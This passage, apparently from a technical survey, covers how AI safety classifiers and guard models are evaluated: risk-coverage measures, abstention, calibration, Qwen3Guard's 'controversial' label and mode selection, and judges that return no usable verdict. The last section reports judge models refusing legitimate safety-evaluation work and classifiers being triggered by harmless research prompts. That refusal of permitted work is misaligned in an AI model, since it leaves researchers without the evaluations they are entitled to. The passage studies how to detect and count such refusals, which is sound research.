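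Generalized risk should not be compared between systems with different coverage. If the classifier withheld half of its 880 verdicts at random, selective risk would on average stay at 6.25% and generalized risk would halve to 2.75%, although the classifier was no better at spotting its mistakes. A classifier that always abstained would have a generalized risk of zero.

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, deals with this by averaging over all levels of coverage. For the list of ten, generalized risk is zero for the first three rows, 10% for the next four, 20% for the next two and 30% for the last. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an AUGRC of 0.095, while averaging the ten values gives 0.11. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that the two methods differ by the error rate divided by 2n. This difference is negligible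 in a large test but can change the result of a close comparison.

### Objections to AURC

Traub and colleagues mainly object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error in the most confident verdict counts towards the selective risk at every level of coverage, and at the lowest levels it is averaged with few other verdicts. With ten verdicts ranked by confidence, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.1, but moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. AUGRC falls by 0.01 for each place an error moves down, wherever it starts.

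This weighting can reward a worse classifier. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with 20 predictions, but ten are enough. The fourth column below gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Classifier | Places of its errors | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 and 10 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
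| B | 5 and 6 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

A and B make the same number of errors and have the same AUROC, but A's AURC is twice B's. C makes more errors than A and ranks them worse, yet has a lower (better) AURC. AUGRC is the same for A and B and is worst for C.

AUGRC behaves this way because it depends only on accuracy and AUROC. With a for accuracy:

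AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC improves whenever either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. For two items chosen at random, it is half the chance that either both verdicts are wrong or one is wrong and has higher confidence than the correct one. Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" in their explanation, but it follows from their formula, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every verdict is wrong.

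Excess AURC also depends partly on accuracy. With a random ranking, it is about 0.09 for a classifier with a 10% error rate and 0.25 for one with a 30% error rate, though the rankings are equally useless.

The choice of measure also affects real comparisons. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image data sets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on five of the six. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a better error ranking than another but scored worse on AURC. It made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones were enough to raise its AURC above the other's. The images behind those confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

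If a classifier confidently flags an item that the benchmark wrongly labels harmless, AURC counts the flag as an error and penalizes it more than almost any other. This is a serious problem for safety classifiers, because people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

An operator who plans to automate only the most confident 20% of verdicts cares mostly about that part of the ranking, which is one reason to weight confident errors heavily. But the selective risk at 20% coverage is a better guide for that operator than an average over levels of coverage that will never be used. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for this purpose, and suggest measuring only part of the area when some levels of coverage are irrelevant. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an example in which a method that does well at 50% to 70% coverage can have a good overall area and still be the worse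 choice at 80%.

AUGRC adds little to AUROC when researchers compare two confidence scores for the same classifier. Accuracy is the same for both scores, so the two measures rank them in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes this and does not count agreement between the measures as separate evidence. AUGRC is more useful for comparing classifiers that also differ in accuracy.

### Testing moderators on the same items

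*Safety-Flag* applies risk-coverage curves to content moderation. It takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, about 1,400 in total, with about half of each sample harmful and half harmless. The benchmarks cover general harms, jailbreaks, toxic dialogue, hostile statements about groups, immoral actions, and innocent prompts that sound dangerous. The paper tests six general-purpose models and four guard models on these items, but it excludes the guard models from the immoral-actions benchmark because they were not built to detect such content.

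The general-purpose models had to choose between flagging and not flagging, so none of them abstained. Only two of their 8,388 replies were unreadable. The study simulates abstention afterwards by setting aside the least confident verdicts, as if they had gone to a person for review.

The table gives each general-purpose model's errors, then its selective risk when it keeps 100%, 80% or 50% of its verdicts. Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

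| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Risk at 100% | Risk at 80% | Risk at 50% | AURC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 |
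| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 |

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B make opposite kinds of errors. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its miss rate is low mostly because it flags nearly everything. OLMo rarely raised a false alarm but passed 54% of the harmful items. The overall error rate shows that both are poor classifiers, but it doesn't distinguish Llama, which would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, from OLMo, which would let harmful content through.

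These profiles depend partly on the wording of the question. The study swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" and tested four models on three of the benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo, the swap reversed which kind of error the model mostly made. On the benchmark of immoral actions, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items and flagging 3% of harmless ones to missing 2% and flagging 73%. OLMo's 54% miss rate therefore applies to one particular prompt and shouldn't be taken as a stable property of the model.

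Withholding the least confident half of the verdicts lowered selective risk, the error rate on the remaining verdicts, for every model. Withholding half at random would leave it unchanged on average. Gemma's selective risk fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

The difference also shows in the share of each model's errors that fall in the withheld half. The reported figures imply about 84% for Qwen2.5-32B, 76% for Gemma and 62% for OLMo, compared with 50% for a random half. A perfect ranking would have put every error in the withheld half, since all six models were wrong on less than half of the items.

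OLMo's AURC is lower than Llama's, but OLMo also made far fewer errors. Subtracting the best possible AURC, approximated as above, leaves about 0.19 for OLMo and 0.17 for Llama. On that measure Llama ranks its errors slightly better, although the gap is probably too small to mean much.

The study also tested three newer or differently trained models for reference. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong less often than Gemma (15.3% against 17.3%) but had a higher AURC (0.093 against 0.082). An operator who chooses a model by accuracy alone could therefore get worse results once the least confident cases go to review.

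Among the guards, WildGuard had the lowest AURC at 0.069, followed by Aegis at 0.083, Llama Guard 3 at 0.094 and ShieldGemma at 0.174. The general-purpose models averaged 0.140 on the same items. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, while ShieldGemma's policy put it at a disadvantage by covering only four types of harm.

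### Pooled and within-benchmark ranking

A model can lower its selective risk simply by being less confident on the harder benchmarks. The withheld half would then come mostly from those benchmarks, and the model's confidence might still not separate right verdicts from wrong ones within any single benchmark. To check for this, *Safety-Flag* also withheld the least confident half of each benchmark separately and averaged the results.

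| Model | Risk at 50%, all items ranked together | Risk at 50%, each benchmark ranked separately |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2% | 29.9% |

For four of the models, ranking items within each benchmark and ranking them all together give results that differ by little more than one percentage point, so most of the benefit comes from ranking within benchmarks. For OLMo and Llama, ranking all the items together gives worse results. For these two models, the same confidence score seems to correspond to different accuracy on different benchmarks. OLMo's calibration error was 4% on Aegis and 45% on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. If OLMo is as confident when it is wrong on BeaverTails as when it is right elsewhere, a single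 confidence threshold will keep many of those errors.

Putting confidence on a common scale within each benchmark before ranking all the items together lowered OLMo's risk to 20.9% but more than doubled the risk for both Qwen models. Separate thresholds for each kind of material worked better for OLMo, but they require the operator to know which kind each item is.

### Why better calibration left the curve unchanged

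All six general-purpose models were overconfident. *Safety-Flag* corrected this with temperature scaling. It fitted each model's temperature, the dividing constant, on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half. Expected calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma's, for example, dropped from 16.9% to 3.7%. The risk-coverage curves did not change.

Temperature scaling changes every confidence value but keeps them in the same order. With two possible answers, the raw score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "flag". Suppose a model flags three items with probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.90. Their log-odds are 6.9, 4.6 and 2.2. Dividing these by a temperature of 5 and converting back gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.61. The order is the same, and all three items are still flagged because their probabilities are still above 0.5.

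An operator who abstained below a fixed threshold of 0.85 would have accepted all three verdicts before the correction and none afterwards. This only moves the operator to a different point on the same curve. Calibrated scores matter for the cost rule, but they don't help a classifier separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't show which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. If it reports 70% confidence on every item and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but an operator can't tell which verdicts to withhold. OLMo is a milder example. Before any correction, it had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six models, at 12.7%, and gained the least from abstention.

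This result depends on using one constant for all items and having only two labels. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) fits a separate constant for each of five models and notes that pooling their predictions can noticeably change AURC, because items from different models can swap places in the order. With three or more labels, even a single constant can change the order.

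### Comparing confidence signals

Besides token probability, the confidence signal used so far, *Safety-Flag* measured confidence in two other ways. It asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10, and it separately sampled five answers to see how often they agreed. The table gives the AURC for each signal. The last column gives the overall error rate, which is the expected AURC of a random ranking.

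| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples | Random ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 0.464 |

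Token probability ranked verdicts best for every model, which made it the best signal for choosing which ones to withhold. Stated confidence ranked them almost as well for most models, but hardly better than random for OLMo. However, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its calibration error was 8.6%, against 19.5% for token probability.

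Ranking by agreement between samples was only slightly better than ranking at random. This may be partly because five answers to a yes-or-no question can split in only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), which leaves many ties. Repeated prompting can work better when the prompts differ, as they did in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

Operators can't always use token probability. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the reference models, doesn't return the probabilities of its answers, so the study could not calculate an AURC for it from this signal. Anyone who uses such a model as a judge has to rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling.

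The six general-purpose models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are small and old by late 2026 standards. Newer models may rank their errors better, and the order of the three signals may change. The largest of the six ranked its errors best, but it ran only once and partly at reduced numerical precision, so this is weak evidence that size helps.

### When harmful items are rare

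Half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, but a live system may receive only a few harmful items per hundred. At that rate, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on false alarms. If 5% of items are harmful, the reported error rates give these results per 100 items.

| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Total errors | Total if a miss counts as ten errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
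| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.7 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.3 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 36.4 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |

The study concludes that OLMo has the lowest loss of the models it tested when harm is rare and both kinds of error count equally. That is correct, but a program that passed everything would have an even lower loss. With random confidence scores, such a program would have an AURC of about 0.05, almost as low as Qwen2.5-32B's on the balanced items, even though it would catch nothing harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B does better.

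Abstention can make the single curve even more misleading. In the list of ten verdicts at the start of this section, four items are harmful and six are harmless. The classifier misses one harmful item, in fourth place, and raises two false alarms, in eighth and tenth.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Harmful items passed | Harmless items flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 30% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
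| 80% | 25% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 50% | 20% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Lowering coverage to 50% reduces selective risk by a third, but only by removing false alarms, and the harmful item still gets through. Plotting one curve for misses and another for false alarms would show this. The miss curve could also use only the accepted harmful items as its denominator. The miss rate would then rise from 25% to 50% as coverage fell, because at that coverage the classifier decided only two harmful items and passed one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* takes this kind of approach, plotting its main safety measure, the rate of misses on critical classes, against coverage.

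Separate curves would be particularly useful for a model like OLMo, whose calibration error was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. This suggests that many of its misses were confident, so abstaining when confidence is low would not remove them. The published tables don't separate selective risk by class, but the study's verdicts and confidence scores are all public, so other researchers can draw both curves and reweight the results for any prevalence of harmful items.

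Abstaining on the least confident items can also change the mix of items that remain. Pugnana and Ruggieri measured this in *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) on financial data, including a set in which 6.7% of borrowers ran into financial distress. A standard method withheld the least confident predictions.

| Target coverage | Accuracy on accepted cases | Distressed borrowers among accepted cases | AUC |
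|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 94.2% | 6.3% | 0.861 |
| 90% | 96.7% | 3.4% | 0.784 |
| 75% | 98.0% | 2.1% | 0.738 |

AUC is the chance that, among the accepted cases, a randomly chosen distressed borrower gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who is not distressed. This AUC fell steadily while accuracy rose. At 75% coverage, the method had abstained on about three quarters of the distressed borrowers but only a fifth of the others. Predicting "no distress" for every remaining borrower would have been 97.9% accurate, so the 98.0% accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the classifier could still recognize distress.

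Pugnana and Ruggieri propose choosing the abstention band to raise AUC instead. Positive cases with low scores and negative cases with high scores lower AUC. Their method estimates the range of scores where these cases overlap, finds the middle of that range and abstains on as many cases around it as the target coverage allows. When positives are rare, this range can lie well below 0.5. On the same data, as target coverage fell from 99% to 75%, AUC rose from 0.868 to 0.904, accuracy stayed at about 94%, and distressed borrowers remained close to 6.7% of the accepted cases.

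Whether that would be an improvement in safety screening depends on what happens to the withheld items. If reviewers see all of them, an operator may want harmful items to be over-represented in the queue, and the standard method achieves that. If nobody reviews them, or if researchers leave them out of the score, keeping the original mix measures the classifier more fairly. AUC measures only how well the scores separate the two classes, so a classifier with a high AUC can still miss most harmful items if its cut-off for flagging is too high.

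## Classifiers with a middle label

Unlike abstention, a middle label such as "controversial" or "needs caution" is supposed to mean that an item is safe under some reasonable policies and unsafe under others. Most benchmarks accept only "safe" or "unsafe", so evaluators must convert the middle label into one of them, and the score can depend heavily on how they do it.

### Policy disagreement and uncertainty

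If a user asks for a graphic murder scene for a crime novel, a writing tool for adults would probably allow the request and a homework app for children would block it. No single answer suits both products, even when the model interprets the request correctly. A coded message that might be arranging a drug deal is a different problem, because both products would block it if its meaning were clear, but the model can't determine what it means.

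A three-label classifier gives a probability to each label: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". In strict mode, the operator treats controversial items as unsafe, so the probability that an item should be flagged is the sum of the "controversial" and "unsafe" probabilities. In loose mode, it is the "unsafe" probability alone.

| Item | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe | Harm, strict | Harm, loose |
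|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Murder scene for a novel | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Possible drug deal in code | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Crude joke between friends | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Choosing strict or loose mode fully determines how to treat the murder scene but barely helps classify the coded message, which is a good candidate for abstention in either mode. The model's uncertainty about the joke is over whether anyone would object, which matters to a strict operator but not to a loose one. A better model would have less uncertainty about the message and the joke, but it should still label the murder scene controversial.

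### How Qwen3Guard learned the label

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines unsafe content as harmful "across most scenarios" and safe content as safe across most scenarios. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or would be judged differently across applications.

The team had about 1.19 million training examples, but few that people or models had labelled controversial. It had noticed that the mix of examples affects how tolerant a model becomes. Doubling the share of safe examples made a model reclassify some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect to create the missing labels:

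1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half it trained a strict model and a loose model, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the item became controversial.
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped correct labelling errors. In the written account of step 2, the strict model gets the extra safe examples, which contradicts the team's finding that these examples make a model more permissive. The team presumably did the reverse.

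In an ideal classifier, doubling the safe training examples halves the odds that an item is unsafe. An item with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.75, or a probability of 0.43, so its verdict changes. An item at 0.95 falls only to 0.90 and stays unsafe. The procedure therefore picks out items near the boundary between the two labels. Some are there because policies conflict, but others may be there because the text is hard to interpret, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between them. "Controversial" is defined by disagreement between applications, but the training labels came from disagreement between two versions of one model. The finished guard learns "controversial" as a separate class and can output it confidently whether policies conflict or the text is hard to interpret.

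### Scores in strict and loose mode

The team tested each model in both modes. The table shows some of the largest differences for the 8-billion-parameter model, as F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis, prompts | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| PolST, Chinese political prompts | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| RTP-LX, Arabic prompts | 88.4% | 43.5% |
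| SafeRLHF, responses | 70.5% | 64.2% |

Which mode scores higher depends on the benchmark. Loose mode scores more than 12 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and about 15 points lower on Aegis. The gap is widest on RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark, where the average over 30 less common languages is 83.9% in strict mode and 43.9% in loose mode.

The Arabic scores also show roughly how often the model used the middle label. An F1 of 88.4% requires precision and recall of at least 79% each. Switching to loose mode removes flags, which normally raises precision or barely changes it. If precision stayed at 79% or more, an F1 of 43.5% means recall was no higher than about 30%. The model must then have labelled more than half of the harmful Arabic prompts controversial. An operator who chose loose mode to allow a little borderline content would let most harmful Arabic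 prompts through.

All of these benchmarks have only two labels, so they can't score "controversial" as right or wrong directly. It counts as "unsafe" in one mode and "safe" in the other. A model that used the label at random would also get two scores.

### Choosing the mode after seeing the scores

According to a note under each table of results, Qwen3Guard's average uses the "optimal mode per benchmark", meaning whichever of its two modes scored higher. The other guards in the comparison have one score per benchmark. Averaging Qwen3Guard's published scores with a fixed mode gives a different result.

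| 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard | English prompts | English responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict throughout | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Loose throughout | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Better mode on each benchmark, as published | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| Best other guard | 87.0% | 79.9% |

On prompts, the published average puts Qwen3Guard three points ahead of its closest rival, PolyGuard, but Qwen3Guard would be slightly behind if either mode were used throughout. On responses, fixing the mode makes little difference, and Qwen3Guard leads the next best, WildGuard, in both modes. Its claim to the best average is therefore well supported for English responses, but for English prompts it depends on how the mode is selected.

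Choosing the higher-scoring mode afterwards inflates the average because the higher of two scores is never below either one. The choice also uses the benchmark's correct labels, which an operator screening new prompts doesn't have. Some of the gain can be luck. If two modes both had a true score of 80%, and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of two points, the higher score would average about 81.1%. The real gain from luck is probably smaller, since both modes use the same verdicts on the same items.

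The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model without the controversial label. Its F1 on English prompts averaged 85.8%, compared with 85.6% in strict mode and 85.1% in loose mode for the matching model with the label. The label therefore improved results on prompts only when the team could pick a mode for each benchmark. On responses, strict mode raised F1 from 82.2% to 83.1%.

Other researchers have handled the two modes more transparently. *PGuard* (2026) compares a new guard with existing ones and uses strict mode for Qwen3Guard throughout. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives each mode its own row. In one of its multilingual comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. Switching from loose to strict moves it from above ShieldGemma-9B (86.0) to below WildGuard (80.1). Loose mode scores about eight points higher here, but on RTP-LX it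 scores lower by a much larger margin, so an operator can't choose a mode just from knowing that the material is multilingual.

### The developers' reply

The Qwen team's explanation is that the benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is strict, so counting controversial items as unsafe matches its labels better, while OpenAI Moderation is more permissive. A guard with only two labels has to suit one and do worse on the other. The team's example is WildGuard, which fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. In its announcement, Qwen attributes Qwen3Guard's consistent performance on both benchmarks to switching between modes.

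The team also found that policies conflict more over prompts than over responses. The team suggests that some benchmark builders allow a borderline prompt because they expect the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the chatbot. This would explain why the choice of mode matters much more for prompts.

This reply is reasonable for the largest gaps. A difference of 14 points on ToxicChat is too big to be luck, and a real operator knows something about its own policy. But that operator has to choose a mode before seeing the results. In a fair test, the evaluators would choose the mode from the benchmark's written guidelines, or from a small labelled sample that they then leave out of the score. The large gaps would probably remain.

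The reply works less well for PolyGuard-Response, a multilingual benchmark of chatbot responses. The team picked the better mode separately for each language, so the 8-billion-parameter model's average uses strict mode for Japanese and Korean and loose mode for Chinese and Arabic. Apart from a two-point gap for French, the two modes' scores differ by less than one point, which looks more like noise than policy. The differences barely change the average.

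### The "needs caution" label in Aegis

NVIDIA had tried a middle label a year earlier. For *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had 12 annotators label conversations between people and chatbots, with at least three annotations for each item. Annotators chose "needs caution" when they weren't sure whether a text was toxic or didn't have enough context to decide. One example in their instructions is "Off-course you want to hurt me!" Unlike Qwen3Guard's middle label, "needs caution" is mostly about uncertainty, although operators can use it to apply different policies.

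The researchers trained two versions of Llama Guard on the data, relabelling "needs caution" as unsafe for the defensive version and as safe for the permissive one. An operator therefore chooses between two models, and users of NVIDIA's software specify which one. Qwen3Guard needs only one model because its middle label is converted to safe or unsafe after the model answers.

The table gives F1 first, then the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes how well a model's scores separate harmful from harmless items across all thresholds.

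| Benchmark | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 / 0.844 | 0.77 / 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 / 0.699 | 0.68 / 0.703 |
| Aegis test set | 0.85 / 0.941 | 0.76 / 0.941 |

Which model has the higher F1 depends on the benchmark, as it does for Qwen3Guard's modes. Both models have almost the same AUPRC, which suggests that they differ mainly in their decision thresholds. Adjusting the threshold of a single two-label guard might have achieved much the same result. If so, a fair comparison would set Qwen3Guard's published average against other guards whose thresholds were also adjusted for each benchmark.

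*ExpGuard* reports both Aegis models on six public prompt benchmarks, so its results can be used to check how much selection alone raises the average. The defensive model averages 75.5% and the permissive one 75.1%. Taking the better of the two on each benchmark, as the Qwen team did with its modes, would raise the average to 77.5%.

The Aegis test set also favours strict classification. It has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 that need caution. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluators always count the items that need caution as unsafe. A permissive model that followed its training perfectly would label all 148 as safe and be marked wrong each time. Its recall would be 639 out of 787, or 81.2%, and its F1 could not exceed 89.6%. If the Qwen team scored Aegis the same way, part of strict mode's advantage there comes from this convention.

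### What a direct test would need

A direct test of a middle label would check whether people disagree about the items that receive it. This requires a benchmark that collects many judgments per item and keeps them all. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) collected at least three annotations per item, offered "needs caution" as an option and measured agreement of about 74%. They then reduced the human labels to a majority vote of safe or unsafe, which discards the individual judgments the test would need.

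Three votes would be too few in any case. If people are evenly divided over an item, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time. If 90% of people would call an item harmful, three annotators will split 27% of the time. With ten annotators, at least nine will agree on an evenly divisive item only about 2% of the time.

Researchers can't tell from vote counts alone whether policies conflict or an item is hard to judge. They could find out by writing a permissive policy and a strict one, and having ten people apply each. Here are three invented results.

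| Item | Flags under permissive policy | Flags under strict policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Murder scene for a novel | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The policies disagree |
| Possible drug deal in code | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The item is hard to judge |
| Instructions for a bomb | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Harmful under both |

A guard that follows Qwen's definition of the middle label should label the murder scene "controversial" but not the coded message. Researchers could then measure precision and recall for "controversial". They should also compare the label with a simple baseline, an ordinary two-label guard with every score near 0.5 treated as controversial. If the trained label did no better at finding items on which policies disagree, it would be little more than an abstention band.

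The Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each response to test how quickly the streaming version of its classifier, which checks text as a chatbot writes it, detects a problem. The team then removed responses with inconsistent annotations, leaving 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included a model's reasoning. Removing them makes sense for measuring speed, but it may have excluded some of the most useful cases for testing the middle label.

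### From label to action

Software has to turn the label into a decision. The *Qwen3Guard* documentation page for Mozilla's any-guardrail, a library that gives different guard models a common interface, describes a "strict" setting that lets only safe items pass. It is on by default, and turning it off lets controversial items pass too. If the library can't find a label in the model's reply, it blocks the item and records a parsing failure.

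The library also converts the three labels to risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. A score of 0.5 means only that the model answered "controversial", whether with 40% or 99% confidence. It doesn't mean that half of such items are harmful, as it would from a calibrated two-label guard. An operator who abstained on all scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would send every controversial item to review, but none of the items on which the model chose narrowly between safe and unsafe. Adjusting the thresholds wouldn't help, because any threshold below 0.5 is equivalent to strict mode and any threshold above it to loose mode.

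*OpenGuardrails* (2025), the paper for a rival guard platform, argues that two modes are too rigid, since an operator might want to be strict about self-harm and loose about politics, or to change sensitivity gradually. It also argues that operators can't tune a threshold because Qwen3Guard gives its answers as text. These objections are fair about the switch between modes but overstated about the model. Qwen3Guard names a category of harm along with its label, and any-guardrail passes on both, so an operator can write a separate rule for each category. Anyone who runs the model directly can also read the probability of each label word and set a continuous threshold.

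The default setting can cause false alarms on harmless prompts. Mozilla reports false-alarm rates of 12.8% on XSTest and 81.4% on OR-Bench, which both include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The documentation doesn't give the mode for these results, but if Mozilla used the default, some of the false alarms may be controversial items that loose mode would have passed. An operator can check this on its own traffic because any-guardrail keeps the original label next to the decision. If the log stored only "pass" or "block", the operator couldn't tell a controversial item from an unsafe one or recalculate the results in the other mode.

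## Judges that refuse or return no usable verdict

Judge models sometimes give no answer, not even a middle label such as "controversial", because they decline the task or their reply contains no readable verdict. In a safety test, refusals are most likely on the items that researchers most need judged. The software that computes the score may drop those items without reporting how many.

### Why a judge declines safety items

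A judge that scores a safety test has to read harmful requests and the replies to them. Developers train language models not to engage with such material, and some companies add classifiers that can stop a request before the model answers. A request to judge a set of bomb-making instructions contains the same text as a request to improve them, so a defence against the second can also block the first. More explicit items are more likely to set off such a defence, so the tested model's worst replies may be the ones that get no verdict.

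*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, used language models to write unsafe test prompts, which reduced people's exposure to the material. It also tried models as judges. In early experiments, many models' safety-first design made them less suitable for both tasks, particularly in languages with little training data.

Harmless work can also lead to refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, recent Claude models have classifiers for areas such as cyber and biological harm, and legitimate security or life-science work can trigger them. Another category covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, whatever the item's subject, and a "reasoning" field in the requested output can trigger it. Many judge prompts ask for reasons before a verdict, so a judge may refuse because of its instructions rather than the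 item. Researchers would then need to change the prompt. Claude's refusals usually include the category name, so researchers can check which kind they have.

### What each kind of failure reveals

A judge's refusal suggests that something in its prompt looked sensitive, but it is poor evidence that the tested model's reply was harmful. If a chatbot declines to help build a bomb, the judge's prompt still contains the user's request. Counting refusals as "harmful" verdicts would penalize a model for the questions researchers chose to ask it.

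Malformed replies often reflect the set-up, and the wording of the prompt alone can change how common they are. In a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the same medical passages under two sets of prompt wordings. Its replies were malformed 32.7% of the time under one set and 12.2% under the other. Some of the wordings did not insist on a one-letter answer. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which tested judges on code comments, found similar effects from language and prompting. One large Qwen judge almost always produced readable output, but often failed in Greek when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Some replies were valid but empty JSON, which a program that checks only the format would count as successes.

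*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, made 486,620 calls to a judge and needed its more lenient parser for fewer than 0.01% of them.

A timeout is usually unrelated to the item, though long items may time out more often. Anthropic's service also returns an error code for some inputs that fail its checks, so a few errors depend on the content.

Refusals are easy to overlook because they don't count as errors. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* classifies a refusal as a stop reason, which explains why a successful response ended, rather than an error, which means the service failed to process the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals, and that a batch job lists refused requests as "succeeded". A job could therefore show a 100% success rate when a quarter of its items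 have no verdict. Retrying rarely helps because the same model usually refuses the same request again.

A refusal can also come partway through a reply. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. If a judge's software keeps it, a parser might find the word "unsafe" in an unfinished sentence and record a verdict that the judge never reached.

### How JudgeSense counts refusals

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense to test whether rewording a question changes a judge's verdict. They gave 25 judges four tasks and asked about each item in two wordings. A judge's consistency score is the share of these pairs in which the two verdicts match, correct or not. They withdrew the first version, from April 2026, after review, and the figures here come from the rebuilt benchmark.

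JudgeSense counts a call as a refusal only if the provider marks the reply as declined. These replies usually contain no text. It counts a completed reply as malformed if the parser can't match it to a permitted label. The software stores the raw text of malformed replies and never assigns them the nearest label.

Providers mark refusals differently. Anthropic uses the code "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A program that checks only for Anthropic's code will report a refusal rate of zero for Google's models, however often they decline. It will also miscount their refusals as inconsistent verdicts, which makes those judges look unreliable. The JudgeSense software therefore keeps all known refusal codes in one list and saves the original code with each call.

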